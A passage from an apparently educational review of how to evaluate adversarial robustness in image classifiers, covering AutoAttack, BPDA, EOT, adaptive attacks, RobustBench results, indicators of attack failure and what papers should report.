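Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. Three of its four attacks use gradients, and some defences contain components that make those gradients useless.

One example is k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k = 1 and a layer's outputs are 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5, the next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the input makes the first two outputs 2.9 and 3.0, the next layer receives 0, 3.0 and 0. The class scores jump at many such points, so the gradient at one point gives little information about the scores on the other side of a jump.

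The network's published robust accuracy was 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, now lists 7.40%, after one run of APGD with cross-entropy and 30 restarts of Square Attack. AutoAttack's figure was more than double this one, the lowest known today, because it runs Square Attack only once under its fixed settings.

For components without a useful gradient, attackers often use the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. BPDA runs the real defence to compute the scores, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function, here g(x) = x, when it computes the gradient. The attacker has to find the component that blocks the gradient and choose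 a replacement, and both depend on the defence.

Randomised defences need another change. If the model draws fresh random numbers r each time it sees an image, one gradient reflects one draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

When Croce and Hein attacked randomised defences, they averaged 20 gradient computations at each step of APGD. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw by the defence can restore the correct label. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests, and more than 10 percentage points lower in seven. For the model JEM-10 at ε = 8/255, it fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

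### Thirteen defences attacked by design

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues built one for each of thirteen defences that had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defences with distinct ideas and say the results of the attacks did not affect their choice. Nearly all the papers that introduced these defences had already reported adaptive attacks of their own.

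Accuracy fell substantially below the original claim for all thirteen defences, and for most of them it fell to the level of a baseline model without the defence. The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to each group behind the defences before publication. One group did not reply, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

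They first read a defence's paper and code to guess which part might fail. They then write a loss that targets this part, choose a way to optimise it, and revise both after each failed attempt. They also record which remedies each defence needed. The totals below count these entries, and most defences appear in more than one row.

| What the evaluation needed | Defences (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing | 7 |
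| Concentrate on the one or two parts that matter | 6 |
| Choose an objective that is easier to optimise, such as a targeted one | 6 |
| Replace a loss that can be high without a successful attack | 5 |
| Use another optimiser or better settings, such as more iterations | 5 |
| Use a stronger attack during adversarial training | 3 |

Better optimisation and settings, the listed remedy closest to changing step sizes and restarts, helped against only five of the thirteen defences. It was the only remedy listed for one of them, a 2019 ensemble by Pang and colleagues. AutoAttack also defeats that defence, reducing the robust accuracy of its two versions from 34.0% to 1.02% and from 30.4% to zero. Against the other twelve, a perfectly tuned PGD attack could still have maximised the wrong quantity or targeted only part of the system.

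The fourth row covers evaluations that used a loss that was a poor proxy for a successful attack. Even an optimiser that always found the highest loss might not have found a misclassified image, so more iterations or restarts cannot fix this problem. The last row covers defences that their inventors had combined with adversarial training. Several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because their training examples were generated with a weak attack.

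The failure of all thirteen defences does not show that every defence fails. The sample favoured unusual mechanisms, and Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), in its review of earlier work, still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, though hard to scale and weak against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

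### Can adaptation be automatic?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the defence, because none of their thirteen attacks would have worked on all the other defences. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) automates a narrower kind of adaptation, in which the attack adjusts to the model in two ways.

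The first concerns the starting points. Before each restart, the attack moves the image to raise some logits and lower others. Attacks commonly choose at random which logits to raise, but Liu and colleagues found that the choices in successful attacks were biased in a direction that differed from model to model. Their attack records the successful choices from the first run and favours similar ones later.

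At each restart, the attack also sorts the images by their current loss and stops working on those with the lowest loss, where it is least likely to succeed. It drops a larger share each time and uses the saved iterations on the remaining images. The dropped images count as robust, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Liu and colleagues report that their attack gave lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of nearly 50 models, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. This makes it more efficient against defences whose gradients carry some information. The attack includes no method for choosing a substitute for a component that blocks gradients, so the result does not contradict the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues.

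### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench tests the models it lists with AutoAttack and also accepts outside evaluations that find lower robust accuracy. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, explains that new defences might otherwise become adapted to AutoAttack. The leaderboard therefore shows both the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has shown, and it ranks models by the second figure.

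As of April 2026, a network from a 2024 study of scaling in adversarial training leads the CIFAR-10 table at ε = 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Mądry's model is 79th with 44.04% robust accuracy, and feature scattering is 88th with 36.64%. The newest entries date from 2024. On CIFAR-100, a 2023 model trained on 50 million synthetic images leads with 42.66% robust accuracy.

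For ordinary adversarially trained models, the two columns hardly differ. For eleven CIFAR-10 entries, the second figure is 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points lower because their developers added Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack. Defences that add a new component to a trained network have shown larger drops. The table gives robust accuracies, in per cent, for four of them.

| Added component | Dataset | Base model, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
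|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 model | CIFAR-10 | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

In every row, the component appeared to raise robustness under AutoAttack, but a further attack brought the figure below the base model's. MeanSparse, published in 2024, removes small deviations of a network's features from their average. A feature whose deviation is removed stops responding to small changes in the input, which probably blocks the gradient. APGD with BPDA produced all three lower figures for MeanSparse. The lower figure for the Neural ODE block, which passes the features through a differential equation, came from adding images that APGD had built on the base model. RobustBench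 ranks MeanSparse second on both datasets, directly behind its base model.

The higher figures are still used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose, and takes robust accuracy from the AutoAttack column. It therefore lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%. That is the correct AutoAttack result, but RobustBench's best known result for the same model is 2.18 points lower.

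Papers also run AutoAttack in reduced form. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which had posed no threat to the models it tests, and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its figures are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. At a robust accuracy of 70%, a random quarter of 10,000 images can be expected to differ from the full set by about 0.8 points by chance. The 0.5-point difference is small, but it is larger than the 0.38 points between the fourth and fifth models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Comparisons within the paper are safer because it tests all its models on the same images with the same attacks.

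When a paper gives only PGD and "CW" figures, without AutoAttack, the 2020 results suggest roughly how much it may overstate robustness. The reported figure may be a few points too high for ordinary adversarial training, and a defence that works in some other way could lose its entire claimed gain.

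## How to tell whether an attack was too weak

Testers can catch many weak attacks by comparing two attacks when they know which should do better. If that one does worse, something is wrong with it. Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of such tests in 2019 from mistakes in published evaluations. They warn that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every test on the list, so failing a test is more informative than passing one.

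### PGD should beat FGSM

PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, while FGSM computes it only once, so PGD should fool the model on more images. If it doesn't, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on a single image at each iteration. A jagged curve suggests the steps are too large. A smooth curve that is still climbing at the end suggests they are too small or too few, as in the network-traffic study where PGD could not reach the edge of the allowed set.

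FGSM is a weak attack, so another attack can beat it and still be too weak. On Mądry's 2017 CIFAR-10 network, PGD-7 beat FGSM, but PGD-20 lowered robust accuracy by another four points. Comparing an attack with FGSM also won't reveal gradient masking that weakens both.

### White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks

An attacker with full access to a model can also run any attack that works without that access. If a transfer attack or a gradient-free attack fools the model on more images than PGD, the model is probably masking its gradients.

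Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image. Suppose PGD breaks 50 of 100 images and a transfer attack breaks 30, including 12 that survived PGD. Although PGD breaks more images overall, it missed adversarial examples for those 12. Counting both attacks lowers robust accuracy from 50% to 38%.

The transfer attack needs a good source model, ideally one that has a similar design to the defended model and was trained on the same data. If a defence adds layers to an existing network, the original network is a natural choice.

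This test fails when the black-box attack is also weak. In 2019, randomised models defeated most gradient-free attacks. Withholding a model's exact scores can also block attacks that rely on them. Attacks that use only the predicted label don't need those scores, but they require many more queries.

PGD can beat a gradient-free attack and still be too weak. On one of Wang and Zhang's 2019 models, APGD with cross-entropy beat the gradient-free Square Attack, as it should, but the model's robust accuracy was still twice as high as under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

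### Accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows

A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one allows, so robust accuracy under a sound attack should never rise with ε. Large budgets also limit how high robust accuracy can be. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, every image can be turned into the same grey square, so with ten equally common classes, at most 10% of images can still be classified correctly. At ε = 1, every possible image is allowed, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

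If the measured curve levels off above these limits, the attack has certainly failed. Unless the tester increases the step size or the iteration count along with ε, the attack will eventually be unable to move the input far enough to use the full ε.

An accuracy curve can fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows and still be much too high at small budgets. The C&W distances on Mądry's MNIST network would give such a curve, because they are almost three times too long at the median.

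### More iterations and restarts should change little

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack does not break more images. They found that white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they cite a 2018 case that needed a million. They also argue that few realistic attackers would be able to run 100 iterations but not 1,000, so a short attack is hard to justify.

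An attack that makes no progress passes this test. PGD with cross-entropy would have passed it on Atzmon's defence, because the gradient had vanished.

Restarts can also give false reassurance. Antoniou and colleagues describe an earlier finding that random starting points can produce nearly identical logits, so the runs end with similar results. One remedy is to spread out the starting points by using the first few steps of each run to push the logits in a random direction.

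### Random search should not win

A random-noise attack uses no information about the model, so it should never succeed on an image where PGD fails. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing this on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand random samples for each.

Random search rarely finds an adversarial example when an image has thousands of pixel values, so passing this test is weak evidence that the attack was strong enough. If one in a million allowed images is adversarial, 10,000 random samples have about a 1% chance of including one, and 300,000 have about a 26% chance.

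When a test fails, the tester can switch off parts of the defence to look for the cause. For a randomised defence, the tester can fix the random numbers. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't stopping it, and the attack itself probably has a fault. Attacking the same network without the defence is a similar check.

### Indicators of attack failure

The tests above compare finished attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead describes signs of problems within an attack and links each sign to a fix.

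| Indicator | Fires when | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Replace the blocking component with a smooth one in the backward pass (BPDA) |
| 2. Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws (EOT) |
| 3. Silent success | The run found an adversarial example but ended on an image that is not adversarial | Return the best image from the whole run |
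| 4. Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | Use more iterations or a larger step size |
| 5. Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| 6. Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

Indicator 2 compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001:

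V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / L₀, capped at 1

If L₀ is 0.5 and four neighbours have losses of 0.45, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.61, then V is 0.11 and the indicator fires.

Indicator 4 tracks the best loss so far and divides the improvement over the last ten iterations by the improvement over the whole run. It fires at 1% or more. For example, if the CW loss rises from −5 to −1 over 50 iterations and had reached −1.2 ten iterations before the end, the result is 0.2/4 = 5%, so the indicator fires. In a ten-step run, the last ten iterations are the whole run, so the indicator fires whenever the attack makes any progress. It does not fire if an attack settles early at a poor maximum.

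Pintor and colleagues found the fault behind indicator 3 in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

The tester checks indicators 1 and 2 on ten images before the main attack, because either problem would make a full run pointless. After the attack, the tester checks indicators 3 to 5, then indicator 6 on a small sample if the attack is still failing.

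### Results on known broken defences

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences by repeating the original evaluations and then applying the suggested repairs. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent on 100 test images per defence, with separate results for APGD using cross-entropy (CE) and the DLR loss.

| Defence | Original attack | Indicators that fired | APGD, CE | APGD, DLR | After repairs |
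|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 1, 6 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Pang's 2019 ensemble | 48 | 4, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A detector by Yu and colleagues | 77 | 4, 6 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 1, 5 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 4, 6 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

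At least two indicators fired for every defence, and repairing the attacks lowered robust accuracy to 9% or less. On the k-winners-take-all network, the original attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images. Indicators 4 and 6 still fired for this network after the repairs, which suggests that its true robust accuracy is below 9%.

The indicators also detected failures of APGD. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD left the distilled network with 99% robust accuracy, and indicators 1 and 6 fired. With the DLR loss, it left Yu's detector with 68% robust accuracy, and indicator 6 fired.

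These results show that the indicators detect known kinds of failure. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong, so the results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet described. No indicator fired on either of two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, but two cases are too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

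Indicator 6, which checks whether an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails, may raise many false alarms. It fired on all six newer robust models that Pintor and colleagues attacked with APGD, including Carmon's, where the unlimited attack failed on three or four of ten images. They call these evaluations unreliable, but later attacks have barely lowered RobustBench's figures for ordinary adversarially trained models. An attack can get stuck far from the original image even when it hasn't missed an adversarial example within 8/255. The sound evaluations also used plain PGD instead of APGD, so the choice of attack may explain part of the difference in results.

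### Automated tuning

The indicators can help the tester decide what to change, but not which new values to use. For tuning by hand, Gowal and colleagues recommend first choosing the optimiser, loss and step size using a single restart, then adding as many restarts as computing time allows.

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for good settings for the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). FMN looks for the smallest successful perturbation by adjusting its budget, ε, during the run. It shrinks ε by a small percentage if the current image is adversarial and increases it otherwise. The percentage starts at 5% and falls during the run. Between these adjustments, FMN takes gradient steps within the current ε.

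HO-FMN tries three losses (cross-entropy, the logit gap and DLR) with each of four combinations of optimiser and step-size schedule, giving 12 configurations. It runs 32 trials of each configuration on the model under test. The first eight trials use spread-out settings. HO-FMN then fits a statistical model that predicts the median distance that given settings will produce, and uses it to choose settings for the other 24 trials. It keeps the settings with the shortest median distance.

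Mura and colleagues tuned the FMN attack for 12 robust models and tested it on 1,000 separate images per dataset. The top configuration gave a lower robust accuracy than default FMN on all 12 models, by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points and about 2.6 points on average.

The gain over APGD was smaller. Compared with the better of two APGD runs, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR, the top configuration gave lower robust accuracy on seven models, the same on one and higher on four. Mura and colleagues report beating APGD on ten of the 12, but for the CIFAR-10 models they count whichever of three configurations did best on the test images.

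No single group of settings suited every model. The best learning rates ranged from 0.03 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with a default of 1.0, and the best value for one ImageNet model was 10. Three of these values lay at the edge of the search range, so a wider search might have done better. Among the seven CIFAR-10 models where plain gradient descent worked best, the momentum coefficient ranged from 0.07 to 0.73. (This attack takes the sign before accumulating, so these values are not comparable with the decay factor in MI-FGSM.)

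Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds for a batch of 128 images on one graphics card, so tuning all 12 would take about 53 minutes per model. Once tuned, the attack produced the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε in about five seconds per batch. APGD took 18 to 20 seconds to search over five budgets and found a nearly identical median distance.

### Comparing components and implementations

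A component that works well in one attack can fail in another. In 2023, Floris, Mura and colleagues tuned an earlier version of the same attack on nine CIFAR-10 models (*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*). Average robust accuracy was 64% to 68% with the logit gap as the loss and 83% to 96% with cross-entropy, compared with 64% under AutoAttack. In the 2024 version, a configuration with cross-entropy was among the three best for two of the nine models, with distances almost as short as the best. The earlier failure therefore probably came from how cross-entropy interacted with the rest of the attack.

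Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, studied such combinations on a larger scale. They split eight known attacks, including PGD, C&W and two versions of APGD, into interchangeable parts:

- four losses
- three ways of weighting the pixels
- three norms
- random start on or off
- C&W's tanh variable on or off
- four optimisers

Combining these choices gives 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Sheatsley and colleagues ran them on seven datasets, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models, under three threat models that also counted computing cost. They ranked each attack by how far its accuracy curve lay above the curve formed by the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each point. The rankings depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and whether the model was robust. A component's benefit also depended on which other components it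 was combined with.

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks in more than 800 configurations and found five programming errors. Their benchmark keeps the best image from the whole run, so the comparison is unaffected when an implementation returns its last image instead of its best.

Their optimality score compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. Let ρ be accuracy without an attack, ε₀ the budget at which all the attacks together reach zero, A the area for one attack and A* the area for the combination:

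optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 10/255, A = 5.4/255 and A* = 3.6/255, the score is 3.6/5.4 = 0.67. Even an attack that scores 1 may not have found the shortest possible distances. The name "PGD" or "C&W" doesn't fully describe an attack unless the paper also gives the library and version.

### Is it fair to tune an attack for each model?

A benchmark that uses the same attack on every model looks fairer than one that tunes the attack for each model. If one defence is tested against 12 attack configurations and another against only the default, the first may look less robust because it was tested more thoroughly.

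But identical settings do not make an attack equally strong against every defence. When both were attacked with the same step size, Wang and Zhang's 2019 defence appeared slightly more robust than Carmon's, although AutoAttack put it 30 points behind.

Robust accuracy under any valid attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lowest valid figure is the best available estimate for each model. This holds even if the tester tunes the attack on the test images, because every adversarial example found within ε is a real error, whatever the settings. Randomised defences are an exception. If a tester runs many attacks on one and keeps the lowest accuracy, some of the errors may disappear when the model classifies the same adversarial images again.

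The objection is stronger when it concerns rankings. If the lowest known figures are 50% for model A and 55% for model B, their true values could still be 49% and 45%. This is more likely if researchers searched A much more thoroughly, and they have an incentive to search hardest for errors in their competitors' models. In a fair comparison, researchers search each model about equally hard, let the attack settings differ between models, and report how many settings they tried. They can also publish the result of one common attack beside the lowest known figure, as RobustBench does.

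### Reading "PGD-20 56%, CW 54%"

Suppose a paper on a new CIFAR-10 defence reports only "PGD-20 56%, CW 54%". If both attacks used the same images, norm and ε, robust accuracy on those images is at most 54%. PGD left 44% of the images misclassified and CW left 46%. If an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 54% down to 10%, depending on how much those two sets overlap. In practice the two attacks probably break mostly the same images.

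"CW" probably means PGD with the CW loss. If it means the original ℓ2 attack, the two percentages may refer to different norms, in which case neither bounds the other.

The small gap suggests that the cross-entropy gradient has not vanished, since a vanished gradient would usually leave the PGD figure far higher. It does not show that 54% is accurate, because the two losses also gave similar figures on Alayrac's model, and both were more than four points above AutoAttack's. The new defence's AutoAttack figure might be one to three points below 54% if the defence is a form of ordinary adversarial training, but it could be far lower if the defence works another way.

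The paper is missing the norm, ε, clean accuracy, step size, restarts, starting point and number of images, along with the iteration count for CW. Without ε, even a correct 54% says little about how robust the model is. Once the reader knows ε, these three runs would be the most informative:

| Run | If 54% is nearly right | If the attacks were too weak |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with targeted DLR, nine targets, 100 iterations each | About 51% to 53% | Well below 50% |
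| Square Attack, 5,000 queries, on the images that survive | Breaks almost none | Breaks many |
| The paper's own CW attack at ε = 1, with a larger step size | 0% | Clearly above 0% |

The targeted run comes first because it changes the loss, the step-size rule and the choice of rival class together. Square Attack then checks for masked gradients without using gradients itself. The third run is useful because the correct answer is known in advance, so a bad result proves that the paper's own attack gets stuck. A defence could still pass all three, especially if one of its components both blocks gradients and disrupts random search. Testing that defence would require an attack designed for that component.

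### What a paper should report

A full description of an attack can be short. Durgule uses only a few lines to list the attack's settings and specify that the worst result counts for each image.

Carlini and colleagues prefer reporting a few different, well-tuned attacks to reporting many similar ones. They also ask researchers to release their code and trained weights. When some of them re-examined a group of 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

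The table lists what the paper in the example should have reported, with invented entries.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, pixel values from 0 to 1, untargeted, white-box |
| Data | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Clean accuracy | 84.9% |
| Attack and code | PGD, with the library and version |
| Loss | CW loss on the logits |
| Step size and schedule | α = 2/255, constant |
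| Momentum | None (otherwise the update rule and its coefficient) |
| Iterations, starts and restarts | T = 100, random start within ε, five runs |
| Success rule | Wrong label at any iteration of any run |
| Randomness in the defence | None (otherwise the number of draws averaged per gradient) |
| Search effort | Six step sizes and two losses tried on 500 images, for this model and every baseline |
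| Checks | Results at twice the iterations, at ε = 1 and under a gradient-free attack |
| Combined result | Share of images that survived every attack |
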